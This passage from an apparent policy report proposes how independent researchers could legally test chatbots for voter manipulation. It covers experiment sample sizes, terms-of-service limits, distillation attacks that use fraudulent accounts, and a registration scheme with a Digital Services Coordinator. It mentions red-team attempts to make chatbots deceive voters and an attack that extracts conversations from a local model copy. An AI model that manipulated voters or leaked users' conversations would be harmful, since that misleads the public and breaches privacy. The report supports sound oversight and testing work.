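Testing that claim would require a new experiment. The team could build its own chatbot on OpenAI's model and randomly assign volunteers to one of four versions, combining party or independent sources with a confident or cautious tone. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 880 people on each side of a comparison. A total of 1,760 would be enough to compare both sources and tones, since every volunteer counts in both comparisons. Finding out whether a confident tone makes party sources more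 persuasive would take about four times as many. The team should avoid the last weeks before a real vote and tell volunteers afterwards which version they used.

### Protection for independent testers

A researcher can open test accounts without asking a regulator, but using them may break the company's rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six restrict what users may enter and what they may do with the answers, and all prohibit reverse engineering, with some exceptions. A test that tries to make a chatbot deceive voters could easily violate such terms, even if the voters are fictional.

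The company could close the researchers' accounts halfway through a study or threaten to sue. The Weizenbaum Institute describes a similar situation on social media before the Digital Services Act, when independent researchers either worked in a legal grey zone or depended on the platforms' cooperation. The Act's right to public data helps people who collect a chatbot's ordinary answers, but it is doubtful that this right covers deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

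Companies have good reason to suspect automated accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers on an industrial scale, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. The company estimates that new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. A university running 200 imaginary voters could trigger the same defences. But if the law protected everyone who claimed to be a researcher, people copying models would claim to be researchers.

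A narrower protection could work. Researchers would register their identity, accounts and test plan with a Digital Services Coordinator, which would keep the accounts secret so that the company could not treat them differently. The company could still block suspicious accounts, but it would have to restore registered ones when the Coordinator asked, and it could not sue over tests within the plan. Researchers would have to accept a limit on the number of chatbot replies they collect, use no real person's data and promise not to train a competing model. Many tests of manipulation need only a few thousand conversations, far fewer than an industrial campaign to copy the model is likely to need.

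Registration would add work for Coordinators, which are already slow to handle data applications. Restoring an account would also show the company that it was a test account, so the researcher might need a new one to finish the test. A dishonest tester could still register. To limit the damage, the scheme could begin with tests for manipulation and exclude weapons and hacking, where a successful test may produce dangerous instructions.

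The protection should not cover attempts to extract other users' conversations from a live service. Annamalai and colleagues avoided this by attacking a local copy that held no real patient's conversation, and they reported the weakness to Anthropic. Testers who find a prompt that makes a chatbot manipulate people could similarly publish how often it works but share the wording only with the company, the regulator and other registered teams who want to repeat the test.
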